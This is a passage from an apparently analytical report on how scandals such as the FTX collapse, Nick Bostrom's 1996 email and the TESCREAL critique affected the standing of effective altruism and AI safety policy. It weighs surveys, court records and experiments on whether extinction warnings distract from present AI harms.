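Of these steps, only personal reform has been tested in a randomised experiment, and that experiment concerned energy bills. The evidence for the others comes from individual historical cases in which several things changed at once. Penrose renamed his journal and also transformed the research, so nobody can say how much the new title alone would have achieved. The Galton Institute is the closest thing to a test of a new name that still referred to the founder, and that name lasted 32 years before the members had to change it again. A new name seems to last when it describes work that people are already doing.

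Excluding Drexler produced the fastest result, if success is measured by funding. But Congress was already keen on the science he had popularised, and the initiative's backers never tested whether Congress would have funded a feasibility study as well. The case for excluding someone is stronger when they have done something wrong and contribute nothing that others cannot supply. Neither was true of Drexler. He had asked an awkward question about a possible catastrophe, and excluding him made it less respectable for others to ask it.

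Outside inquiries were most useful to people who needed something to cite. The American regulator could reject petitions about the climate emails because it had examined the claims one by one. The inquiries probably did little to win back conservatives who had stopped trusting scientists, since that distrust was political and predated the emails. Who picks the investigators also matters. Critics objected that the University of East Anglia had commissioned the Russell review of its own staff, and MIT's professors had similar doubts about a law firm that MIT already employed.

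The evidence for donor rules is the weakest, mainly because when a rule works there is no scandal to observe. MIT's case does show the harm that can follow when there are no rules. Three senior people improvised and chose secrecy, and the university then had to explain a decision that no one had formally made.

Apart from any strategy, geneticists and climate scientists also had the advantage that people could check their claims independently. Those who distrusted Fisher could breed fruit flies, and those who distrusted East Anglia could consult temperature records kept by other groups in other countries. Drexler had designs and calculations for machines that nobody had built, so it was much harder to separate his idea's reputation from his own. Warnings about a catastrophe that has not yet happened face much the same problem, at least where officials cannot check the argument themselves.

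## The FTX collapse and its aftermath, 2022 to 2024

Effective altruism and AI safety were much more exposed to Sam Bankman-Fried than MIT had been to Epstein, because he was a very large donor and the movement's most famous member. His downfall is well documented, with sources including court records, a charity regulator's report and several surveys, but most of them concern effective altruism rather than AI policy.

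### What Bankman-Fried was to the movement

Bankman-Fried was a third-year student at MIT when he met William MacAskill, as Tiku recounts in *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny* (2022). He later worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports effective altruist conferences and local groups, before founding the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research and then the exchange FTX. Alameda's first employees and funding came largely from effective altruists, so the movement helped make him rich before he donated to it. By January 2022 investors valued FTX at $32 billion, and that year he became the second-biggest Democratic donor of the midterm elections, according to Stars and Stripes (2022).

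Sam Bankman-Fried gave mainly through the FTX Future Fund. In its first grantmaking update, the fund reported making 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million, in roughly its first four months (FTX Future Fund, 2022). The largest share, $34 million, went to effective altruism. AI received $20 million in 76 grants, the most grants of any cause, but they averaged about $260,000, compared with about $1 million for biological risk. Many of the AI grants came from "regrantors", more than a hundred people who were given budgets to distribute on the fund's behalf. One researcher received $42,600 for a salary and computing time to work on AI alignment. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, received $1 million for three years of work on AI policy and skilled immigration.

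Twenty million dollars in four months was a lot for a field as small as AI safety, and people were planning careers and organisations around the much larger sums the fund had talked of giving. When FTX collapsed, the field lost this expected money as well as the grants the fund had already promised.

### The collapse and the conviction

In November 2022 the trade publication CoinDesk published a balance sheet that seemed to show Alameda relying heavily on FTT, a token issued by FTX itself. The whole business collapsed within the month (Fortune, 2024). On 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy filing, the Future Fund's team resigned. In their letter, the five signatories, including Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and MacAskill, wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that paid for the fund. They also warned, without giving a total, that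 the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to.

Bahamian police arrested Bankman-Fried in December 2022, and a New York jury convicted him in November 2023 on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. On 28 March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $11 billion. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York put the theft from customers at over $8 billion in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, and said he had spent some of the stolen money on investments and millions of dollars in donations to politicians of both parties.

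### Money returned, and money that stayed

The managers of a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover money the company gave away before it failed. FTX's grantees therefore had to worry about grants they had already received, as well as expected grants that would never arrive. One grantee was Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers service 80,000 Hours and several other projects. In late 2023 it announced that it had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity's share was $4,246,503, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), which leaves about $22.5 million for the American one.

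The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, had opened its inquiry five weeks after the bankruptcy. Two of the British charity's trustees had ties to FTX. One ran the FTX Foundation and the other was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. It was not always clear whether they were acting for the charity or for its donor. The regulator found no sign that anyone had mishandled a conflict of interest, but until October 2022 the charity had not required new trustees to disclose potential conflicts. Both men resigned during the inquiry. The regulator concluded that the remaining trustees had acted quickly and diligently after FTX collapsed.

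Effective Ventures also hired the law firm Mintz, which found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures published little beyond that conclusion, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. As at MIT, the institution under suspicion had chosen its own investigators, although in this case a public regulator was also investigating some of the same issues.

Some people in the effective altruism movement had distrusted Bankman-Fried for years. Several of Alameda's early staff quit in 2018. One of them, commenting on the Future Fund team's letter on the movement's online forum, recalled telling a few people at the time that Bankman-Fried belonged in a jail cell, and supposed that they had taken it as hyperbole. Someone from Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, wrote that almost everyone he had asked told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied much more than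 most people. Lightcone took a Future Fund grant anyway. People posted these recollections after the collapse, when everyone had a reason to remember having doubts, and none claimed to have expected fraud on this scale. If the recollections are roughly accurate, the movement's leaders were poor at acting on warnings about a friend and donor, even if they did not know about the crime, and that is a reason to trust their judgement of people less.

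FTX's biggest contribution to AI was an investment in the AI company Anthropic. Bankman-Fried put in $500 million when Anthropic was worth $3.4 billion, according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024). That was 25 times what the Future Fund had spent on AI by June 2022. In March 2024 the estate agreed to sell about two-thirds of its 8% stake for $884 million, BTW Media reported, with the largest portion going to a company aligned with Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund in the United Arab Emirates. Those shares had cost FTX about $333 million. The sale raised money for FTX's creditors and took none from Anthropic, which had already received its $500 million. So most of the money FTX put into AI safety stayed there, if one counts Anthropic as part of the field, which many people wouldn't.

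### How effective altruists reacted

Rethink Priorities, a research group within the movement, was already running its annual survey of effective altruists when FTX fell. In December 2022 it worked with the Centre for Effective Altruism to add questions about the crisis. Of the 3,567 people who completed the annual survey, 1,012 answered the new questions. Another 300 answered them through a separate link, making 1,312 in all.

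About 47% of respondents agreed that the community had responded well so far, 21% disagreed, and the rest mostly took neither side. But 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, other than those who worked for FTX and Alameda. Average satisfaction with the community was about half a point out of ten lower than people remembered it being before the crisis. Among the 951 people who rated both periods, 43% gave the present a lower score and 4% gave it a higher one. Bad news can make people remember the past as better than it was, but satisfaction ratings in the annual survey, which had begun before the crash, also fell once the crisis started, among committed and casual members alike.

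The crisis gave 58% of respondents concerns about the movement's central organisations, but only 25% had concerns about its principles. Those who gave higher priority to longtermist causes, including AI, were less concerned on every such question and trusted the central organisations more. This suggests that the part of the movement closest to AI policy was the least shaken, even though Bankman-Fried's Future Fund existed to pay for longtermist causes.

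The sample probably understates the damage, because people who had quit in disgust were unlikely to fill in a survey of effective altruists. Those who stayed don't seem to have avoided the subject. About 80% of those asked the FTX questions answered them, close to the 83% who had agreed to answer optional questions before the crash. The timing is a bigger problem, because the survey closed on 1 January 2023, months before the trial and before other bad news came out.

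In February 2023, TIME published accounts from seven women who described misconduct within the effective altruism community, including harassment, coercion and sexual assault. TIME interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Much of the alleged abuse happened in the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues often lived together and dated one another, and where a few people controlled access to jobs and grants. One woman alleged that a prominent man in AI, nearly twice her age, had tried to groom her when she was starting out in the field. Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism acknowledged receiving roughly 20 complaints a year, of varying seriousness, but questioned whether the movement was to blame for a problem found throughout society. The man behind one of the incidents published *A statement and an apology* (2023) soon afterwards.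 That month, the British charity told the Charity Commission about a past safeguarding incident involving one of its trustees, who resigned.

These reports make it hard to tell how much FTX contributed to any later loss of standing. Someone who left the movement in March 2023 might have left because of the fraud, the harassment, or the disclosures about racism that had begun in January. FTX may also have indirectly caused some of the damage from the harassment report, since Bankman-Fried's fall had, as TIME noted, brought effective altruism under closer scrutiny. The December survey avoids this problem because it closed before the article appeared.

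### Whether the public noticed

Most Americans had never heard of effective altruism, so the FTX collapse could not have lowered their opinion of it. Estimates of how many had heard of it differ widely between the polling company YouGov and the team behind the December survey, which also polled the general public.

| Survey of US adults | Claimed to know of effective altruism | Passed checks that they did |
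|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 (1,000 people) | 22% | not checked |
| Rethink Priorities' researchers, 2022 (6,130 people) | 19% | 2.6% |
| The same researchers, October 2023 | 16% | 3%, or about 1% on a stricter standard |

YouGov asked people whether they were familiar with effective altruism. Some people say yes to such questions out of habit or to avoid looking ignorant, and others think they recognise the term because "effective" and "altruism" are ordinary words. The researchers went further and looked for signs that respondents had come across the term or had a basic idea of what it meant. If their figure of 2.6% is about right, almost nine in ten of the people who told YouGov they knew of the movement were mistaken. YouGov also found that 81% of those who claimed to know of it approved of it. Most of them presumably approved of the idea of being altruistic and effective, which few people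 would oppose.

The share of people who passed the checks hardly changed between 2022 and October 2023, so a year of headlines about FTX did not make effective altruism widely known. However, small changes are hard to detect when only about 3% of people pass. The same researchers found that people who knew about FTX had more negative attitudes towards effective altruism, but this is only a correlation.

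Another of their surveys, after the collapse, included 233 people who had encountered effective altruism. It asked what they thought the term meant and where they had first heard of it. Thirteen of them, or 5.6%, mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. The published results first gave this number as 18 and later as 13. The 18, or 1.1% of everyone surveyed, included five people who mentioned FTX but had not encountered effective altruism.

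More than 5.6% of these 233 people may have thought less of the movement, since nobody asked them whether they had a low opinion of it, or why. Someone who discovered effective altruism through a book in 2019 and came to despise it in 2022 could have answered both of the questions they were asked without mentioning FTX. A direct question about people's concerns would have been a better test.

A national sample also contains very few of the people who matter most to policy. If 1% of Americans know of effective altruism, a survey of 1,000 adults will include about ten who do, and probably no congressional staff or machine-learning professors. The opinions of those staff and professors could have collapsed without changing any of these figures. They were also far more likely to have read about FTX and known whose money it was.

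### Politicians and their staff

Within days of FTX's collapse, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and Representative Jesús García had given the donations they received from Bankman-Fried to charity, according to Fortune (2022). García had received $2,900. In December, Greg Casar, a congressman-elect from Texas, promised to give away nearly $7,000 from people linked to FTX, according to The Texas Tribune's *More Texans give away campaign donations from Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022). In February 2023, FTX's new managers wrote confidentially to politicians and campaign groups to ask for the money back. Schwartz (2023) put the political donations from FTX and its executives at $93 million.

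The largest recipients took much longer to give up the money. NOTUS's *Political Committees Are Still Forfeiting Crypto Kingpins’ Tainted Contributions* (2026) reports that House Majority PAC, the main fundraising group for House Democrats, surrendered $6 million in November 2024. Its Senate counterpart still owed $1 million of its $3 million in June 2026. Bankman-Fried applied to President Trump for a pardon that month.

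This shows that politicians no longer wanted to be associated with his money, but not that anyone had changed their mind about AI. Gillibrand had co-sponsored a cryptocurrency bill that he supported, and most of the politicians he donated to had no particular connection to AI risk. Giving away $2,900 is also an inexpensive way to end bad publicity. Evidence that the scandal hurt AI policy would need to show that an office stopped meeting AI safety advocates because of it.

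There is somewhat better evidence that people began to hide their ties to the movement. In the December survey, 38% agreed that the crisis had made them less likely to associate publicly with effective altruism. *Effective Altruism (and the adjacent communities) has a Sexism problem*, an angry post on the movement's forum, complains about people who call themselves "EA adjacent" because they want its benefits without "the baggage of crypto scams or sexual harassment scandals".

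People in government had more reason than most to distance themselves from effective altruism, since a link to Bankman-Fried could now harm their careers. But Rethink Priorities compared its respondents by age, gender, race, engagement and favoured cause, not by profession, so its 38% figure doesn't measure how many policy staff did so. People who gave higher priority to longtermist causes were less inclined than others to distance themselves. A staffer who stops mentioning effective altruism may still make the same arguments about AI to the same officials. In that case the ideas keep their standing even as the label loses it, at least until somebody reports the connection.

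### Pandemic prevention without its patron

Bankman-Fried put far more political effort into pandemic prevention than into AI. No event comparable to ChatGPT's release revived interest in pandemic prevention, so what happened to pandemic policy after November 2022 gives some idea of how the scandal might have affected AI policy without ChatGPT.

Bankman-Fried's campaign for pandemic funding was in trouble well before FTX fell. In 2021 he and his brother Gabe began lobbying Congress to spend $30 billion on preventing future pandemics. By May 2022 this had "basically failed", according to the journalist Theodore Schleifer, whose account Election Law Blog reproduces. The big spending bill of 2021 contained nothing close to that sum, and the bill then failed too. In March 2022 Congress also dropped $15 billion for fighting COVID-19, as reported in The Week's *A lack of pandemic funding means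 'playing with an infectious disease fire'*. Bankman-Fried then spent about $12 million trying to get Carrick Flynn, an unknown candidate who had lobbied for the cause, into Congress, but Flynn lost his primary.

The brothers also tried to bypass Washington by backing a California ballot measure that would have raised the tax on personal income above $5 million by 0.75 percentage points for ten years. Official analysts expected it to raise between $500 million and $1.5 billion a year, half of it for a new state institute to detect diseases and prevent pandemics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What’s the fate of California’s pandemic preparedness ballot measure* (2023). The Bankman-Frieds' lobbying group contributed $12 million and Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy $9.5 million. The campaign gathered about a million signatures but deliberately submitted them a day late, which moved the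 vote from 2022 to 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California’s public health tax is dead for the year* (2022), the reasoning was that voters might feel better about the economy by then and the governor might agree to a deal in the meantime.

The collapse hurt this campaign's leadership, funding and political support. Gabe Bankman-Fried stepped down from the lobbying group that month, according to InfluenceWatch. The ballot campaign's cash fell from more than $15 million at its peak to $78 at the end of 2023, as *The Last Trace of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Political Ambitions* (2024) reports, and politicians who had lined up to support the measure stopped talking about it. The scandal also gave opponents an easy line of attack. As one person put it to the Los Angeles Times, "Why does a convicted criminal get to decide the future of California policy?" One of the measure's proponents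 replied that the idea had come from his own work on a website that tracked COVID-19. In June 2024 the backers withdrew the measure in return for a promise of legislation, according to KFF Health News' *Children’s Health, Pandemic Readiness Measures Scrapped From Calif. Ballot*.

Other institutions distanced themselves from the donor without giving up the subject. Devex reported that Stanford University took down its announcement of a $1.5 million Future Fund grant for research on preventing pandemics. ProPublica (2022), a nonprofit newsroom, returned the $1.6 million it had received from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation and promised to fund its pandemic preparedness reporting in other ways. Hostile commentators did not separate the donor from the subject. The Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, used the links to FTX to mock public health experts in general as people who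 wanted money to campaign for more lockdowns.

In Washington, though, supporters of pandemic preparedness won a significant victory soon after the collapse of FTX, whose founder had funded the cause. In late December 2022 Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created a White House office to coordinate preparedness. Senators had introduced the bill in March, so it owed little to the events of November, but the scandal evidently didn't stop it. By March 2024 most of Congress had moved on from pandemics and the renewal of an older preparedness law had stalled, according to Axios (2024). Even then, a spending bill included an extra $65 million for the agency that helps companies develop vaccines and treatments. Think Global Health reports that the White House office had no director after President Trump returned to power in January 2025, but the change of government explains that better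 than a fraud more than two years earlier.

Public weariness could account for much of the decline. *A New Era in Health Security*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the anger many Americans felt at institutions that had failed to protect them from COVID-19, and compares it with the aftermath of the 1918 flu. Pandemics are therefore an imperfect stand-in for AI, because official interest in AI was rising in 2023.

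A fairer comparison is between pandemic projects that depended on Bankman-Fried and those that did not, since voters were equally tired of COVID-19 in both cases. The California measure and his family's lobbying group lost their money or their leader. The federal bill passed, and the vaccine agency's budget went up. This suggests that the scandal did harm, but mostly to projects that relied on his money and were closely linked to his name. One weakness of the comparison is that he backed the most ambitious proposals. A tax on the rich worth up to $1.5 billion a year would have struggled in California without any scandal, while an extra $65 million in a federal spending bill is easy to miss.

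Moskovitz had put $9.5 million into the California ballot measure and was still extremely rich, yet the campaign ended 2023 with $78. A second donor was not enough to save a project that had become known as Bankman-Fried's. Moskovitz also remained a funder of AI safety, and within days of FTX's collapse his foundation offered to consider helping groups that had lost FTX money. Helping them was easier than saving the ballot measure, because most of the AI grants had paid for research and training, which could continue under a new funder without winning a public vote.

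AI policy was also less exposed to the scandal in November 2022. Bankman-Fried had not attached his name to any AI proposal as prominent as the California measure, so opponents had no obvious bill to attack. They brought him up later, once there were AI bills to oppose.

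## Racism and eugenics associations, 2023 to 2024

Two months after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Nick Bostrom apologised for an email he had written as a student in 1996. Bostrom had supplied some of AI safety's central arguments, so critics could ask whether the attitudes in the email had also shaped those arguments. That question made little sense about the fraud at FTX, because Bankman-Fried had only given the field money.

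### The email and the apology

Bostrom sent the email to the Extropians list, an unmoderated mailing list about future technologies, during a discussion of offensive ways of communicating. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, quotes it at length. He gave "Blacks are more stupid than whites" as an example of a blunt sentence, and said he liked it and thought it true. He wrote that Black people probably had a lower average IQ than humanity in general, though he might be wrong about the facts, and that he did not dislike them. He said most people would hear the sentence as hatred, which he spelled out with a racial slur. He warned that talking like this to outsiders might not work and could lead to "some personal damage".

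In January 2023 Bostrom learned that someone was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material. *Nick Bostrom’s perfect congruence with bigotry*, a hostile opinion piece by the Editorial Board, identifies the finder as Émile Torres, a philosopher who had left the longtermist movement and become a fierce critic of it. Bostrom published the email himself on 9 January, with a letter. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called the email disgusting, said it did not represent his views "then or now", and noted that he had apologised on the list within 24 hours of sending it.

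The rest of the letter drew further criticism. Bostrom left it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups. He said he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured wide parental choice in genetic screening, including for some kinds of enhancement. Cherwell observed that the original email did not seem to mention eugenics, so Bostrom had apparently raised the subject himself. Some readers defended the letter as technically accurate. *Does EA understand how to apologize for things?*, a post on the effective altruism forum, replied that people judge an apology by how well it apologises, and called Bostrom's one of the worst its writer had ever seen.

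Journalists quickly connected the email to Bostrom's academic work. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reported that critics considered longtermist thought eugenicist, particularly Bostrom's concern about "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children. He had listed this as a possible existential risk in 2002, although he expected other developments to make it irrelevant first. This concern is a better reason than the email to examine his scholarship, since it is part of his published work.

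### How Oxford and effective altruists responded

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy said on 13 January that it did not moderate its members' opinions but rejected the views and language in the email. The university opened an investigation, and Bostrom later added an excerpt from the outcome, dated 10 August 2023, to his website. The excerpt states "we do not consider you to be a racist" and accepts his apology as sincere. Bostrom chose the excerpt, and it contains an ellipsis, so it is only a partial record of the investigators' conclusions.

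On 12 January 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism posted a one-paragraph statement on the movement's forum, *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (Hashim, 2023). It condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" and said that effective altruism rests on the belief that all people count equally.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, attacked the statement in the top-voted comment. He thought that people do matter about equally, because human minds differ so little, but that this was a factual judgement the movement could in principle revise. Others replied that giving everyone's interests equal weight is one of effective altruism's most basic principles. One member accused the Centre for Effective Altruism of "publicly knifing" a founder figure. The Centre replied on the forum that it had drafted the text as a quote for journalists,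 and that posting it there was a mistake.

The statement was a quick and easy way to try to insulate the movement from the scandal, and it put a clear condemnation on record for any reporter who asked. But it also started a long public argument on the movement's own website about whether people count equally, and no survey measured whether it improved outsiders' opinion of the movement.

### A Swedish newspaper and a forecasting conference

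The same month, the Swedish magazine Expo, which monitors the far right, reported that the Future of Life Institute had offered $100,000 to a foundation behind Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. The institute had issued a letter of intent in 2022, but said that it withdrew the offer that November, after further checks and before the press became involved, and that it never paid any money. Critics also suspected favouritism because the brother of Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the institute, had written for the newspaper. The institute denied favouritism.

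If the institute's account is right, its checks worked but should have come before the letter. A glance at the newspaper's website would presumably have been enough. The affair did not noticeably reduce the institute's ability to attract support. Thousands of people signed its March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

Manifest, a conference about forecasting and prediction markets, took place in June 2024 at Lighthaven, Lightcone's venue in Berkeley. The Guardian reported that the speakers included several people associated with race science or eugenics. The best known was Richard Hanania, who had written for white-supremacist websites under a pseudonym when he was younger and had since disowned those articles. The same report also described the FTX estate's attempt to recover about $5 million from Lightcone.

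Manifest was not an AI safety conference, and attending it did not commit anyone to a view about race. But the organisers had invited the speakers recently, so they could not use the usual defence of Bostrom, that he was a student writing in 1996. A 2024 forum post, summarised by Longterm Wiki, described Bostrom's email, the Swedish grant and Manifest as a pattern of excessive charity towards racist views. No single incident supports so serious an accusation, but the dispute on the forum over the Centre's statement gives it some weight.

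### Why the Future of Humanity Institute closed

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed on 16 April 2024, fifteen months after he apologized for the email. According to its closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising starting in 2020, at least two years before the apology. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The freeze would have shrunk the institute even without the email, so the timing of the closure does not show that the email caused it.

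Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* reports that Bostrom blamed "administrative headwinds" and a "pressure to conform", while his colleague Anders Sandberg described a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Both men had reason to prefer an administrative explanation to one involving scandal, though the 2020 freeze supports their account. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* includes a gentler version, which compares the institute to a colourful fish that outgrew its hole and upset the neighbours. It also quotes what it calls a "non-statement" from Oxford, which described the decision as difficult and praised the institute's contribution.

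The email may have influenced the second decision, because the faculty stopped renewing contracts only a few months after the university finished investigating Bostrom. He had also lost some support among effective altruists, and a March 2023 post on their forum was titled "Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI". Faculty minutes or testimony from the decision-makers could settle the matter, but neither is public. On the available evidence, the email was at most an additional reason to close an institute that the faculty had been restricting for years.

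The closure also harmed AI policy less than it might have, because the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute and did much of its policy work, had become independent in 2021.

### The claimed descent from eugenics

In April 2024, the month the institute closed, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published a paper in the online journal First Monday about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any intellectual task. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, the paper argues that the framework that motivates much of the effort to build AGI is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

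*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes the paper's argument, which starts with two waves of eugenics. The first was the selective breeding of Galton and his followers, which takes many generations. The second emerged in the 1990s, after genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation.

Transhumanism connects the two waves. Globaia's guide to the paper dates the word to 1957, when the biologist Julian Huxley, a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society, popularised it. At a 2023 event transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said eugenicists moved towards transhumanism by asking why they should stop at producing the best possible human, through selective breeding or technology, instead of creating a superior species.

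Gebru and Torres trace the other movements in the TESCREAL acronym to transhumanism. Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, and Bostrom wrote his email on its mailing list. Singularitarians expected a machine that would improve itself until it far surpassed people. Modern cosmists wanted to colonise space and re-engineer the universe, and one of them, Ben Goertzel, gave AGI its name. Gebru and Torres include rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism because their members, donors and hopes overlap with those of the other movements. Torres said the two coined the acronym while writing their paper because repeatedly listing the affiliations of people like Bostrom had become unmanageable.

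Gebru and Torres argue that the groups share a picture of the future in which AGI brings either paradise or extinction. In their view, fear of extinction has not stopped believers from building AGI, because they think the possible benefits justify the risk. Gebru and Torres also find the prejudices of the old eugenicists throughout these communities, including a preoccupation with IQ.

Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody should try to build AGI and that researchers should build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. They argue that engineers can test a system only if they know what it is for, and a system meant to do everything has no specific purpose. They also say that attempts to build AGI have already used enormous resources and harmed marginalised people, while the language of safety lets companies avoid responsibility.

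### History, attitudes and the recommendation

The claim of historical descent from eugenics is strong for transhumanism and weaker for the later movements in the TESCREAL acronym. Huxley was a eugenicist, and Bostrom was an Extropian. But effective altruism started with a pledge to give to charity, and Wiener's 1960 warning about machines came decades before the Extropians. Gebru herself said at the Truthdig event that the movements in the last four letters do not have to be transhumanist, although longtermists seemed very much like transhumanists to her. She thought the feature common to all seven movements was the utilitarian habit of maximising some quantity. Utilitarianism is older than eugenics, so sharing that habit does not show that the movements descend from eugenics.

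The moral claim is that racist and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in these communities. The evidence is largely individual statements, such as Bostrom's email and favourable references to Charles Murray, a writer whom critics accuse of scientific racism. People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023) adds an argument by Nick Beckstead, an early longtermist, that saving a life in a rich country matters substantially more because rich countries innovate more. These examples are real and damaging, but they cannot show how common the attitudes are without a count or a comparison with other academic and technical communities. Torres said that such attitudes "pop up everywhere" once one starts looking for them, but anyone who searches for offensive statements will naturally find some.

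The recommendation against building AGI does not depend on either of the other claims. A regulator need not know about Galton to agree that an all-purpose system is impossible to test properly, and could accept the whole genealogy but still think that AGI will cure diseases. Some of the people being criticized also want much the same thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Torres and Gebru include in the TESCREAL bundle, argues for an indefinite pause in AI research.

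### One movement or several

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped, while the investor Marc Andreessen says that people who delay it will have blood on their hands. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan concedes that the label can help outsiders, to whom these groups look similar, much as Republicans and Democrats would to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. Yudkowsky and Andreessen do share assumptions that most people don't, for example that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars.

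Torres answered this at the Truthdig event by describing accelerationists and "doomers" as two schools within one movement that want the same future and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That description is reasonable as intellectual history but nearly useless as a guide to policy, because a legislator deciding whether to restrict AI has to choose between those two positions.

Brennan also thinks the real dispute is factual. On his view, whether people worry about AI or climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten extinction within thirty years, whatever they think about future generations. This seems right about priorities, but it leaves much of the paper unanswered. Brennan says little about eugenics and a lot about Torres's scepticism about economic growth, and so he also judges an argument by the person who makes it.

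An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Penrose used Fisher's statistical methods to argue against eugenics, and they worked just as well. Bostrom's email might reasonably make a reader more careful with anything he wrote about intelligence in human groups, but it is almost no evidence about whether people could control a machine much more capable than they are. Other researchers can examine that question without relying on him.

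### Whose harms get attention

Critics can grant that origins do not make an argument false and still argue that they influence which harms a field studies, which is a better reply than repeating the genealogy. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) tested a version of this claim by using a language model to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, and overtook ethics papers in 2025. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities.

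Much of that contrast comes from the definitions. The study defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, and classed papers on social bias as ethics unless they treated bias mainly as a problem of advanced AI. Silva acknowledges that the absence of race research from safety is partly "true by construction". The 11% has a similar problem, because catastrophic risk alone did not count as harm to people, even in papers about preventing human extinction.

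A test based on vocabulary is more convincing. The study found 254 papers that focused on race and recorded how each described the harm, whatever the paper's category. Only 3 used the language of safety. In some of the others, researchers showed that toxicity filters or alignment training, which are meant to make AI safer, harmed speakers of African American English, but treated this harm as a subject for a different field.

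Eugenics is not needed to explain why the safety papers neglected race. Machine-learning researchers tend to study what they can measure on a model, which would lead them to neglect both race and extinction. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, and about 1% studied people. Catastrophic risks were also rare, with control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk together accounting for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Ethics research grew as safety research did, from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69, although both might have grown faster without competition from safety research.

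### Whether extinction warnings distract people

The charge that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms has much wider support than the charge about eugenics. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public discusses risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in Nature that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Some advocates invited the charge of distraction. Silva quotes Tegmark saying in 2023 that once humans are extinct, all the other issues "cease to even matter".

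*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether such narratives distract ordinary readers. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants in the first experiment answered questions about what AI could do. Those in the second answered questions about how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter, and those in the third answered all three kinds of question.

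As expected, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Whether the headlines distract people from immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, depends on how they affected views of those harms.

| Question about immediate harms | Change in the earlier experiment | Change in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
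| Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first experiment) | +0.12 |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second experiment) | +0.07 |
| How much would they matter? (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second experiment) | +0.11 |

A distraction effect should produce negative numbers, and only one of the six is negative. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested (adjusted p-value 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, did not reproduce it, although it was not an exact replication, because participants in the second experiment rated one statement of each kind and those in the third rated them all. The results still mostly count against distraction. In the third experiment, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

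These experiments provide little evidence about institutions. A reader can worry about a second problem without worrying less about the first, but a ministry that assigns twenty officials to loss of control cannot also assign them to discrimination in hiring. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, accepts that the findings are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

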